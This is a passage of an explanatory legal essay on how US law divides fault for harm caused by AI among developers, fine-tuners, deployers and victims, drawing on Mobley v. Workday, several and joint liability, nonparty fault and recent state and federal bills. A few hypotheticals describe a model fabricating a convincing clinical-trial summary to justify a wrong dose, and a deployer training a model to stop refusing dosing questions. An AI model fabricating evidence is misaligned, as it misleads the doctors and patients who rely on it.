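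On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) gives the hearing date for both requests as 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday acted as an agent or that its software discriminated.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions", and says each customer switches on and configures the features. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from both the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, the software may not have caused many of the rejections, whoever Workday was acting for.

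In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang defends Lin's approach. An agent normally acts under someone else's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that employers keep enough control because they can disable features, audit results, overrule decisions or end the contract. This argument is too broad, since customers can do most of those things with a spreadsheet, which isn't an agent.

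Chang's more useful test is how much weight recruiters give the software's output. If they almost never overrule a recommendation, the vendor is effectively making the decision, but if they treat it as one input among several, the vendor isn't an agent. The answer may then differ between employers, which supports Workday's argument that a court would have to examine agency job by job. In 2025 Lin thought the central question, whether the system disadvantages applicants over 40, was common to the whole group however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. But she was applying a lenient standard then, and will now have to look at the evidence more closely.

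*Mobley* concerns discrimination statutes, and the patient can sue the developer for negligence without calling it an agent. The case won't divide fault between Workday and the employers, because no employer is a defendant. But its reasoning suggests when a vendor should share the clinic's duties. A company that runs the clinic's advice service and sends patients dosing advice before any clinic employee sees it has taken over part of the clinic's job. A developer that only publishes weights has not taken over any of that job, and Chang agrees that it is not the deployer's agent.

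### Doctors between the model and the patient

The division of fault changes if a doctor reads the model's advice before the patient does. Under the **learned intermediary doctrine**, a drug manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has generally met its duty to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can judge how the warning applies. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* suggests that the doctrine may also protect a developer when its AI works in the background, for example by suggesting a dose for the doctor to consider.

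The developer's argument is strongest if the developer accurately described the model's limits and the doctor could easily have caught the mistake. Suppose the model recommends ten times the usual dose, the patient's chart shows kidney disease, and the doctor approves the dose without reading the recommendation or the chart. A jury could put most of the fault on the doctor, and the clinic chain would be liable for that share if the doctor was an employee. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes a related case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, in which the court relied on a software licence that made the clinic finally responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. Such a licence is good evidence of the role the clinic accepted, although the patient never agreed to it.

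Now suppose the developer told clinics that the model cited only verified studies, but the model recommends twice the usual dose and supports it with a convincing summary of a clinical trial that never took place. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* points out that this reverses the usual assumption about expertise, because a busy doctor is less able than the developer to detect a fluent fabrication. The developer's assurance also gave the doctor a reason not to check. Much of the blame should therefore shift back to the developer, and the doctrine would not protect the developer because its warning was misleading.

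The doctrine covers only claims about warnings, so the patient could still argue that the model's design was defective. It also fits poorly with the original example, in which the model advised the patient directly and no doctor exercised judgment.

Doctors may face criticism whether they follow the model or overrule it. Choi explains that the law judges doctors by the customs of their profession, but customs for using AI are still forming. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that under English law, a doctor is not automatically negligent for declining to defer to a system that outperforms the average physician. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* describes how Japan's health ministry treated AI as a tool in 2018 and left final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician. That rule is clear, but it could make a doctor responsible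 for errors that no doctor could have found.

Sometimes the clinic is more to blame than the doctor or the developer. *Beyond Automation* notes that meaningful oversight can depend on organisational arrangements the clinician doesn't control, and that organisational failure is separate from professional fault. A clinic that gives doctors 20 seconds to review each recommendation can't reasonably shift the blame to them because they signed off.

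### Is the deployer best placed to prevent harm?

The main argument for giving deployers a large share of the fault is that they can often prevent harm at the lowest cost. The clinic chain knows which patients have kidney disease, hears their complaints and can require a pharmacist to approve every dose. A developer whose model has thousands of uses cannot do this for each one. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads *Moffatt* similarly, since the tribunal evidently thought Air Canada was better placed than a customer to make the chatbot accurate. But an airline or a clinic may be much worse placed to do so than the company that trained the model.

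Deployers reply that they often can't see how the model works. The clinic chain doesn't know what the developer found in its safety tests, and even if it could download the weights, its staff couldn't tell from them when the refusals might fail. This is a good reply to a claim that the chain should have discovered a hidden flaw. But like a small fine-tuner, the chain can still check common dosing answers, and it can avoid using the model for patients with kidney disease.

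The chain's share of the fault should therefore depend heavily on how often the error occurs and what the chain was told. If ten test questions would probably have revealed the dangerous dose, the chain should bear a substantial share even though the model was opaque. If finding it would have taken hundreds of attempts, and the developer knew about the problem but didn't disclose it, more of the fault belongs to the companies upstream. The chain's best protection is to ask for the developer's and fine-tuner's test results before deployment. If they refuse, it can limit the model to tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

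## Who pays when a party is insolvent, missing or protected by contract?

Suppose the fine-tuner in the running example, which has 45% of the fault, goes bankrupt with no insurance. The developer still has 20%, the clinic chain 30% and the patient 5%. Which state's law applies mainly determines how much of her $1,000,000 loss the patient recovers.

### Who absorbs the fine-tuner's $450,000?

Under several liability, the patient bears the fine-tuner's unpaid $450,000 share as well as her own $50,000. She recovers $500,000, of which the developer pays $200,000 (20% of the loss) and the clinic chain pays $300,000 (30%).

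Under joint and several liability, the other two companies cover the fine-tuner's $450,000 share. The patient can collect her whole loss minus her own 5%, or $950,000, from either of them. If they split the fine-tuner's share in proportion to their own fault, 20 to 30, the developer pays $180,000 of it and the clinic chain pays $270,000. The developer then bears $380,000 in total and the clinic chain $570,000.

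Another approach is **reallocation**, which divides the uncollectable share among everyone who is left, including a victim who was partly at fault. The remaining percentages total 55, so the developer bears 20/55 of the loss (about $364,000), the clinic chain 30/55 (about $545,000) and the patient 5/55 (about $91,000). She recovers about $909,000. The Uniform Apportionment of Tort Responsibility Act, a model statute for states, takes this approach, according to the Florida Senate's *Apportionment of Fault of Nonparties in Negligence Actions* (2007).

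Reallocation can cost a victim much more than it costs this patient. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Ambriz v. Kress*, in which an injured driver was 20% at fault and one defendant was 10% at fault. The driver had to absorb two thirds of what another, insolvent defendant could not pay.

California's *Civil Code section 1431.2*, which voters adopted in 1986 as part of Proposition 51, makes liability several for non-economic damages but leaves it joint and several for economic ones. The patient's recovery therefore has two parts:

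- **Economic loss:** $600,000 minus her own 5% is $570,000, which she can collect from either solvent company.
- **Non-economic loss:** the developer owes 20% of $400,000 ($80,000) and the clinic chain owes 30% ($120,000), which makes $200,000.

She recovers $770,000. The $230,000 she bears consists of her own $50,000 and the fine-tuner's $180,000 share of the non-economic loss.

The table assumes that the developer and the clinic chain split any amount they have to absorb in proportion to their fault.

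| Rule | Patient recovers | Developer bears | Clinic chain bears | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| California's split rule | $770,000 | $308,000 | $462,000 | $230,000 |
| Reallocation | $909,000 | $364,000 | $545,000 | $91,000 |
| Joint and several | $950,000 | $380,000 | $570,000 | $50,000 |

California's rule is harder on people with little income to lose. If the patient were retired, with $200,000 in economic losses and $800,000 in non-economic losses, she would recover $190,000 of the economic losses and $400,000 of the non-economic losses, or $590,000 in total.

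The Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* makes a defendant jointly and severally liable only if its share of fault exceeds 50%. No company in the running example exceeds that threshold, so the patient would recover $500,000 in Texas. The threshold also means that a small shift in fault can sharply increase what a defendant owes. If the clinic chain has 50% of the fault, the fine-tuner 35%, the developer 10% and the patient 5%, the chain owes $500,000. If one percentage point moves from the fine-tuner to the chain, the chain becomes liable for $950,000. It can recover only $100,000 of that from the developer, so the shift costs it an additional $350,000.

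### Blaming a company that is not in court

The patient may see little point in suing a bankrupt company, and a bankruptcy filing usually halts lawsuits against it. In many states, the other defendants can still ask the jury to assign the bankrupt company a percentage of the fault, which lawyers call **nonparty fault**.

The best-known case on nonparty fault began with a car accident in Florida. Ann Marin was a passenger in a car that her husband, Ramon, drove into a guardrail. She sued Marie Fabre and Fabre's husband, who owned the car Fabre had been using, alleging that Fabre had changed lanes in front of the Marins. The Fabres replied that Marie had been parked on the shoulder with a flat tyre and that a different car had cut the Marins off. Florida law at the time did not let Marin sue her husband. The jury put 50% of the fault on him and 50% on Marie Fabre, and the judgment for Marin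 was for $7,750 in economic damages and $350,000 in non-economic damages.

In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court cut the non-economic damages in half, which left Marin with $182,750. A state law had replaced joint and several liability for these damages with a system of percentages. The majority held that a percentage only makes sense if the jury compares the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident, including people the victim did not or could not sue. Otherwise the Fabres would owe everything because the driver was Marin's husband, but only half if the driver had been a friend.

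The legislature had acted after a case in which a woman's fiancé ran into her car at a Walt Disney World attraction. The jury assigned 85% of the fault to him, 14% to her and 1% to Disney, and Disney had to pay 86% of her damages. Chief Justice Barkett, dissenting in *Fabre*, thought the law could equally be read to divide fault only among the parties to the lawsuit. She preferred that reading because she believed an innocent victim should receive full compensation from a negligent defendant. Her objection is about as strong for a patient who never chose the fine-tuner and could not check its finances.

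Florida has since extended several liability to economic damages, with limited exceptions, in its current statute, *Comparative fault* (Florida Senate, 2026). A defendant that wants to blame a nonparty must raise the issue in its pleadings, identify or describe the nonparty, and prove at trial that the nonparty was at fault.

Under several liability, the developer and the clinic chain both have a strong incentive to blame the absent fine-tuner. Each percentage point of fault that moves from the chain to the fine-tuner saves the chain $10,000 and costs the patient $10,000. If the two companies persuade the jury to assign 60% to the fine-tuner, leaving 15% for the developer and 20% for the chain, the patient's recovery falls from $500,000 to $350,000. When every company is in court and able to pay, each has a reason to expose the others' mistakes. But when the fine-tuner is gone, the other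 two may do better by agreeing that it was entirely at fault. The patient then has to defend the conduct of a company that injured her, probably without access to its records.

Under joint and several liability, she would still collect $950,000 despite the same tactic, as long as her own share of fault stayed at 5%.

The Florida Senate heard complaints about nonparty fault from both sides. Victims' lawyers said defendants blamed nonparties vaguely and named them only shortly before trial. Defence lawyers answered that they often could not identify the nonparty until they had seen the evidence. Being blamed may also harm the nonparty. In one Florida case, a doctor learned that an expert witness had blamed him for a patient's death, but the court refused to let him join the lawsuit to defend his reputation.

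In 2007, the Senate's researchers counted 28 states that let juries assign fault to nonparties and 18 that did not. The law was unclear in the other four. Connecticut had adopted a broad version of the nonparty rule and dropped it a year later. Its juries now consider only the parties and people who have settled or been released, so a defendant that wants to blame anyone else has to bring them into the lawsuit. That seems a better rule for AI supply chains, since a fine-tuner in the case has to hand over its training data and test results. The rule helps little if the fine-tuner has dissolved and nobody kept the records.

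### Fine-tuners that nobody can identify

People can publish a fine-tuned model under a username and disappear. Suppose the clinic chain downloaded its medical model from an anonymous account. Florida lets a defendant blame an unnamed nonparty if the defendant describes that person as specifically as practicable. The username and the model's page might meet that requirement, but the chain would also have to prove that the fine-tuning was careless.

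Texas is stricter. A defendant there can ask the court to designate a **responsible third party**, normally at least 60 days before trial, and the judge must strike the designation if there is no real evidence against that person. If the person is unknown, there must also be a reasonable probability that they committed a crime. A defendant could therefore designate an unidentified hacker who tampered with a model, but probably not an unidentified hobbyist who trained it badly. If the jury cannot assign fault to the hobbyist, the companies' shares will usually be larger.

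A Texas jury's finding against a responsible third party does not bind that party in any later case. If the patient tracked down the fine-tuner after the trial, she would have to prove its fault again. A second jury might find it not at fault, and she would then be unable to recover that share of her compensation from either the original defendant or the fine-tuner. Texas used to give victims an extra 60 days to sue a newly designated third party after the ordinary deadline had passed, but repealed that rule in 2011. A defendant now generally cannot designate someone after that deadline if it failed to disclose the person in time.

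Blaming an anonymous fine-tuner may not help the clinic chain much in any state. A jury could easily decide that giving patients dosing advice from an unknown person's model was careless in itself, and increase the chain's share of the fault.

### What happens when one company settles

Practitioners told the Florida Senate that most nonparties on Florida verdict forms were former defendants that had settled. Suppose the fine-tuner is still bankrupt and the developer pays the patient $100,000 before trial. The jury later assigns the developer 20% of the fault, which would have cost it $200,000.

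Under several liability, the clinic chain owes its own $300,000 no matter how much the developer paid. The patient ends up with $400,000 and bears the shortfall from the developer's low settlement.

Under joint and several liability, the result depends on how the law credits the settlement to the clinic chain.

| Credit for the developer's $100,000 | Clinic chain owes | Patient receives in total |
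|---|---|---|
| The amount paid ($100,000) | $850,000 | $950,000 |
| The developer's share of the fault (20%) | $750,000 | $850,000 |

If the clinic chain gets credit only for the amount the developer paid, the chain bears the cost of a low settlement, and the patient has little reason to hold out for more because the chain will make up the difference. A credit for the developer's percentage of fault makes her more careful about settling, but she has to guess what a jury would decide about the developer before she has seen all of its evidence.

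Texas normally credits the amount paid, but a defendant in a health care liability claim can choose the percentage credit instead, as long as it does so before the case goes to the jury. In the example above, a clinic chain with more than half of the fault would want the percentage credit. If the developer had paid $300,000 and the jury still assigned it 20% of the fault, the chain would be better off with the credit for the amount paid.

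A settlement can also end the other companies' claims against the company that settled. Texas doesn't allow contribution from a settling party. California protects a settling party from such claims only if the settlement was in good faith, which makes it harder for a developer and a patient to agree on a token payment and leave the clinic to pay the rest.

### One defective product or two?

California's rule on non-economic damages has an exception for defective products. Shawn Wimberly seriously injured his face and teeth when the fork on his mountain bike broke. A Taiwanese company had made the fork for Derby Cycle, the distributor. It used thinner tubing than Derby's designer had specified, and the tube cracked during welding. Derby sold the forks without testing them. The manufacturer settled for $135,000, and a jury found the fork defective and set Wimberly's economic damages at $105,168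 and his non-economic damages at $300,000.

Derby wanted the jury to divide the fault among itself, the designer, the manufacturer and the bike shop. Since the manufacturer had made the bad weld, Derby might then have owed little or none of the $300,000. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp* (1997), the California Court of Appeal refused, holding that when a defective product is the only cause of an injury, every company in its distribution chain is fully liable under strict liability. Otherwise victims would in effect have to prove carelessness to recover their non-economic damages, and strict liability is supposed to make that proof unnecessary. Derby owed $270,168, the full award minus the settlement. Any claim it had against the others was for indemnity, and the manufacturer's settlement may already have ended that claim.

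A year later, the same court considered the case of a man who had encountered several defective products. Angelo Arena worked at a naval shipyard in Washington State from 1946 to 1977 and developed cancer from asbestos. Owens-Corning had sold one kind of insulation used there. Another company, ACL, had supplied raw asbestos to Eagle-Picher, which put it in an insulating cement. Eagle-Picher was under bankruptcy protection by the time of the trial.

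In *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1998), the California Court of Appeal held that the trial judge should divide the non-economic damages between the products where the evidence allowed it. The companies in each product's supply chain remained jointly and severally liable for that product's share. ACL was therefore liable for the harm from the cement containing its asbestos, even though a bankrupt company had made the cement.

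ACL's position is close to that of a developer whose fine-tuner has gone bankrupt. Suppose a California court treats AI models as products and finds that the base model and the fine-tuned version are one defective product. The developer and the fine-tuner would then count as a single unit with 65% of the fault, and the developer would owe 65% of the non-economic loss ($260,000) instead of 20% ($80,000). The clinic chain would still owe $120,000 for its own carelessness, and the economic damages would stay at $570,000. The patient would recover $950,000 instead of $770,000, and the developer would pay the extra $180,000.

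The patient could argue that this is one product because the fine-tuner adjusted an existing model and resold it. In *Arena*, the court stressed that the asbestos fibres had not changed when Eagle-Picher mixed them into cement, and that the fibres themselves caused the disease. If the base model already contained the wrong dose and fine-tuning left it there, *Arena* is a good comparison for the patient.

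The developer would answer that fine-tuning created a new product, with a different purpose, behaviour and seller. It could cite *Walker v. Stauffer Chemical Corp.* (1971), which the *Arena* court distinguished. In *Walker*, a company supplied sulphuric acid in bulk to a firm that turned it into a drain cleaner, which exploded. The supplier was not strictly liable because the firm had substantially changed the acid. *Walker* seems the better comparison if the wrong dose came from the fine-tuner's own mislabelled table.

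It makes more sense to ask where the defect came from than how many of the model's parameters changed, since a small change can remove a safeguard and a large one can leave an old error in place. The accidental loss of refusals is still a hard case. If a court finds that the refusals were too fragile when the developer released the model, the patient can argue that the same defect was present throughout the chain. If it finds that they were adequate, the developer is not strictly liable and the one-product rule does not apply to it.

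"Two products" also doesn't quite fit a base model and its fine-tuned version. Arena breathed dust from separate insulation products, each of which could have injured him by itself, whereas the patient used only one model. The description would fit better if a clinic bought a dosing model from one company and a separate program for catching dangerous answers from another, and both failed.

William Dimitrouleas, a federal judge in Florida, took a position like *Wimberly*'s in *Universal Property & Casualty Insurance Company v. Amazon.com Services, LLC* (May 2026). An insurer had sued Amazon over a house fire that it blamed on a replacement e-bike battery, and Amazon wanted the jury to assign fault to two companies further up the supply chain. The judge wrote that he was unlikely to allow this in a strict liability case, and that Amazon could probably seek indemnity from those companies instead.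 His order was provisional, and an appeals court might disagree. Amazon has a serious argument because Florida's statute expressly covers strict liability claims.

Texas is one of the states that protect innocent sellers. The Texas Legislature's *Liability of Nonmanufacturing Sellers* makes an exception for a seller whose alteration of the product caused the harm. A fine-tuner could easily lose this protection, whereas a company that merely resold the model might keep it. A seller can also lose the protection when the manufacturer is beyond the court's reach. If a foreign manufacturer ignores a properly served lawsuit, Texas law treats it as out of reach unless the seller can bring it into the case. A Texas company that resells a foreign developer's model therefore takes on some risk that the developer will never appear.

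### What a contract can change

Companies can agree in advance to divide a loss differently from how a jury would. In Texas, a contractual right to indemnity prevails over the statutory rules on percentages. Suppose the clinic chain promised to indemnify the developer for all claims arising from the chain's use of the model. If the fine-tuner were bankrupt and liability were joint and several, the chain would have to cover the developer's $380,000 and would bear the full $950,000. The patient would receive the same amount with or without the promise.

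The law limits such promises. Texas courts, for example, enforce a promise to cover another company's negligence only if the contract makes this clear, and Colorado has banned some indemnities between AI developers and deployers. Even a valid indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it can't pay. If the fine-tuner promised to cover the developer's losses and then went bankrupt, the developer might recover only a few cents on the dollar.

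A Texas statute, the Texas Legislature's *Manufacturer's Duty to Indemnify* (2026), requires manufacturers to indemnify blameless sellers. It does not cover losses the seller caused, for instance by negligently modifying the product. Even if a model counts as a product, a fine-tuner whose careless training caused the injury could not claim indemnity under it.

A **liability cap** limits what one company owes another. Suppose the contract between the developer and the clinic chain caps the developer's liability to the chain at $60,000, including for contribution claims. If the patient collects $950,000 from the chain, the chain can recover only $60,000 from the developer instead of $380,000, and bears the remaining $890,000.

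But the patient never agreed to the cap, so she could collect the $950,000 from the developer. The developer could then recover $570,000 from the chain and would bear the remaining $380,000 itself. The cap doesn't reduce that $380,000, because it limits what the developer owes the chain and gives the developer no right to recover its own share. The developer's cost therefore depends on which company the patient collects from, unless the contract also includes an indemnity.

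If the fine-tuner breaks a ban on unsupervised medical advice in the developer's **acceptable-use terms**, the developer may have a claim for breach of contract. That claim doesn't protect the developer from liability to the patient if the developer was careless or its model was defective, and suing a bankrupt fine-tuner would recover very little.

Open-weight licences usually give a developer even less. Common permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, disclaim warranties and liability for damage the licensed work causes. This disclaimer may defeat a claim by the fine-tuner that downloaded the model, but it is less certain to bind the clinic chain, which may have accepted only the fine-tuner's terms. Permissive licences also do not normally require people who download the model to cover the developer's losses when someone is injured. A developer that wants such a promise has to write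 it into its own licence, and would then depend on whether downloaders it does not know can pay.

These terms don't normally bind the patient, because a contract can't take away the rights of someone who did not agree to it. The question becomes harder if she clicked "accept" on the clinic's own terms before using the model. Courts enforce some waivers, particularly for risky recreation, but tend to be more suspicious of them in medicine. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to give up any negligence claim before it would admit him. The Supreme Court of California refused to enforce the agreement, partly because someone who needs treatment is in no position to bargain.

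A contract can still help an outsider by ensuring there is money to collect. The clinic chain could require the fine-tuner to carry $1,000,000 of liability insurance that covers AI advice. If the policy paid the fine-tuner's $450,000, the patient would recover $950,000 even under several liability. But somebody has to check that the policy exists. *Amazon faces $452,000 fire claim from homeowner's insurer*, in Insurance Business, describes a lawsuit over another house fire. The insurer alleges that Amazon's contract requires outside sellers to have insurance but that Amazon does nothing to verify it. The other defendant is a company in Shenzhen, which the insurer has to serve through an international treaty.

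## What have US legislatures said about dividing fault?

Colorado and California have passed laws specifically about fault for harm involving AI. Both leave most of the general law on dividing fault in place. Bills in Congress and Illinois would change it much more.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado's law concerns software that helps to make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* divides fault when such a decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination laws. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and its main rules are:

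- Courts allocate fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault for the violation.
- The section creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits.
- The victim bears no share unless existing law already allows it.
- A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and the tool materially influenced the decision.

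The statute creates no new right to sue. A rejected job applicant must still sue under existing law, and only the attorney general can enforce the statute's disclosure rules.

Ordinary Colorado tort law would govern the overdose in the running example because the overdose isn't discrimination, and the statute expressly preserves product liability law. But section 1707 could apply to the clinic chain if the chain used a model to decide which patients to accept and turned away disabled people as a result. The statute exempts many health care providers from its other main sections, but not from section 1707.

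Suppose a vendor sells a tool that predicts which employees would benefit from management training. The vendor describes no other use in its documentation, advertising or contracts. An employer instead uses the tool to reject job applicants, and it gives older applicants lower scores. One of those older applicants proves unlawful age discrimination and a loss of $100,000.

If hiring had been a documented use of the tool, a court might have assigned 60% of the fault to the vendor for biased training data and 40% to the employer for never checking the results. The vendor would then owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000. Because hiring was not a documented use, the vendor owes nothing under section 1707, no matter how biased its tool was.

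The employer should then owe the whole $100,000. It might argue that it should pay only $40,000 because the vendor was still 60% at fault, even though nobody can collect the vendor's share. This reading seems weak, because the section preserves a deployer's liability for using a tool in a way the developer never intended. However, that clause applies only if the developer gave the deployer the required documentation, including the tool's intended uses and known limitations. The vendor's exemption has no such condition, so a vendor that supplied no documentation could still claim the exemption.

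Any one item on the list of uses is enough to keep the vendor in the case. If a brochure recommended the tool for hiring, or the vendor's engineer set it up for that purpose, the narrower documentation would not protect the vendor. But the list does not include foreseeing the misuse or knowing about it. This is more favorable to developers than the law in the many states where a manufacturer may have to guard against foreseeable misuse.

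The limit may also be weaker than it looks, because another subsection preserves any liability a developer has "separate and apart from" section 1707 for breaking state law. An applicant could try to sue the vendor on another legal basis, and courts would have to decide how far the intended-use limit still applied.

Section 1707 also restricts indemnities. If the vendor's contract required the employer to cover all discrimination claims, that requirement would be void for the $60,000 the vendor owed because of its own conduct. It could still be valid for an undocumented use if the vendor had supplied the required documentation. Either company may buy insurance.

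### When a fine-tuned model has a new purpose

Under Colorado's definitions, fine-tuning matters most when it changes a system's intended use. If a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on old hiring records and sells it for screening applicants, that company becomes a developer under the statute. The original developer stops counting as one, because an unaffiliated company changed the system's intended use. The original developer would then owe nothing under section 1707, even if the screening tool's bias came from its own training data.

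That exclusion refers to systems a developer makes "commercially available", so it less clearly covers weights that a developer gives away. That developer might instead rely on an exclusion for suppliers that don't actually know their component is in a decision-making tool.

If the developer had already marketed its model for hiring, and the fine-tuner only adapted it for hiring warehouse workers, both companies would remain developers. A court would compare their fault even if most of the bias came from the fine-tuning. A change can therefore remove the original developer from the case only if it gives the model a new use, however small or extensive the change is. New York's common-law rule instead depends on whether the change made a safe product dangerous.

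The statute doesn't cover a chatbot that gives consumers information if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids using its output in them. Whether the statute applies may therefore depend on one sentence in the developer's terms.

The record-keeping rules should help anyone trying to prove where a fault arose. For at least three years, developers and deployers must keep records showing that they complied with the statute. A developer's records must include version identifiers and change logs, which could help an expert compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

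### California rules out one excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law isn't limited to discrimination, so it would cover the patient's overdose, and it applies to the developer, the fine-tuner and the clinic chain. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

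The clinic chain could not argue, for example, that it owes nothing because the model chose the dose by itself, but it could show that the dose came from the fine-tuner's mislabelled table. The fine-tuner could answer that the chain had ignored two earlier complaints. The jury would divide the fault among the companies and the patient, though some jurors might still be tempted to blame the AI.

The outcome is less clear if the developer's expert testifies that the model acquired an ability nobody could have predicted. The developer can't use that testimony to argue that the model acted on its own, but can use it to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A judge would probably admit the testimony and explain the difference to the jury, which may struggle to apply it.

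The statute doesn't make anyone liable. The patient still has to prove carelessness or a defect, and a defendant can still argue that a user's crime was a superseding cause.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue AI companies in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, for carelessly failing to give adequate warnings, or for breaking an express promise about the system. The developer would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse.

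The bill's definition of "developer" includes anyone who designs or substantially modifies an AI system, and its definition of design includes fine-tuning. The original developer and the fine-tuner in the running example would therefore probably both count as developers.

A deployer faces much less liability under the bill. It is liable as a developer only if it makes a substantial modification, or if it intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use and that misuse causes the harm. The clinic chain did neither. It was careless about testing the model and checking the answers, but the bill doesn't make a deployer liable for that.

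If the deployer has no liability of its own and asks to leave the case, the court must dismiss the deployer once the developer is in court and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be held liable in its place and then have to seek indemnity. These rules resemble state laws that protect innocent sellers, but the clinic chain wasn't innocent. The patient could probably still sue it for negligence under state law, since the bill overrides only conflicting state laws and lets states keep stronger protections.

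These rules are written for a single developer. Suppose the fine-tuner, with 45% of the fault, is bankrupt, while the original developer is solvent and in court. The clinic chain would argue that the court must dismiss it from the case because a developer can pay. The patient would argue that the chain must pay the fine-tuner's $450,000 share. The bill refers only to "the developer", so both readings are possible.

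The rule on shared fault is also confusing. It would make the developer and deployer "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but limiting each company to its own portion sounds more like several liability. An indivisible injury has no such portions, so a court would probably have to use percentages of fault instead.

To make foreign developers easier to sue, another provision would require them to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making their systems available there. A developer also could not unreasonably limit its own liability in a contract with a deployer. The clinic chain could use that rule to challenge a $60,000 cap on what the developer owes it.

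### Would removing safeguards count as a substantial modification?

The AI LEAD Act defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the system's purpose, function, design or intended use and "was not authorized or reasonably anticipated" by the developer when the system left its control. The developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by such a change.

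Suppose the clinic chain downloads an open model and deliberately trains it to stop refusing dosing questions. Developers know that people do this, so a court would probably find that the developer reasonably anticipated it. The change would then not be a substantial modification, so the developer could not use this defence. A licence prohibiting the change would probably not help, because a developer can anticipate something it has forbidden, and the most natural reading of the definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the developer either authorised or anticipated.

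As a result, the more predictable the clinic chain's tampering was, the harder it is to hold the chain liable for a substantial modification. The patient could instead argue that the chain intentionally misused the model, especially if the licence banned unsupervised medical advice. She could also argue that the chain became a developer when it redesigned the model.

Even without the defence, the developer is liable only if the patient proves a defect, carelessness or a broken promise. The defence covers only strict liability, and only harm that the modification alone caused.

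Two other proposals show how much the wording matters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced as SB 3590, would make a deployer liable as a developer after a "material and substantial change", but doesn't define the phrase. The *product liability model bill one pager* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, describes a model state law that would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the AI model. If a deployer deliberately removed a model's safeguards, as the developer expected, but kept using it for the same purpose, the developer would probably still count as the manufacturer under the Institute's proposal, while it is unclear whether the Illinois bill would make the deployer liable as a developer.

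| Law or proposal | Relevant change | Would the removal count? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's statute | Materially changes the system's intended or documented use | Probably not |
| AI LEAD Act | Neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and changes the purpose, function or design | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 3590 | Material and substantial | Probably |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Substantial and unforeseeable | No |

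The Illinois wording makes it easiest to hold the company that removed the safeguards liable. The other wordings do more to keep the original developer in the case, which matters when the company that removed the safeguards has disappeared. A better definition would probably treat each company's liability separately, since holding one liable is no good reason to release the other.

### Two Illinois bills that pull in different directions

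SB 3590 borrows much of its structure from the federal bill but is easier on developers, partly because it has no strict liability claim. As written, it also makes a developer liable "only if" the victim proves careless design, inadequate warnings *and* a broken promise about the product. Few victims could prove all three. The sponsor may have meant "or", but a defendant would rely on the text.

The bill also excludes some deployers, including any business with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users. A clinic chain with 500 employees and 9,000 patients on its system could escape liability under the bill. A five-person firm that substantially modifies a model would still count as a developer.

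The bill divides damages by percentage for deployers that can still be held liable. Suppose the clinic chain materially changed the model and is liable as a developer, and the jury keeps the shares from the running example. The chain could subtract the 65% that belongs to the original developer and the fine-tuner and the 5% that belongs to the patient, leaving it owing $300,000. If the fine-tuner were bankrupt, the patient could not recover the fine-tuner's share from the chain. Another sentence in the bill allows joint and several liability, but only for a "portion of harm", which creates the same difficulty as the federal wording. A victim's own fault would reduce her damages but never bar her claim.

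The second bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

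A developer with a 20% share for ordinary carelessness would owe nothing for such a disaster, and the victims or the other companies would bear its share. Perversely, the developer could also owe less when more people are hurt. If one patient suffers an overdose, it owes $200,000, but if the same flaw seriously injures 100 patients and a court treats this as one critical harm, it may owe them nothing. The required safety protocol may prevent some disasters, but a developer can publish one without taking reasonable care.

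### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act would also attach liability to the most advanced models, but it offers developers no comparable bargain. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026, followed by a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

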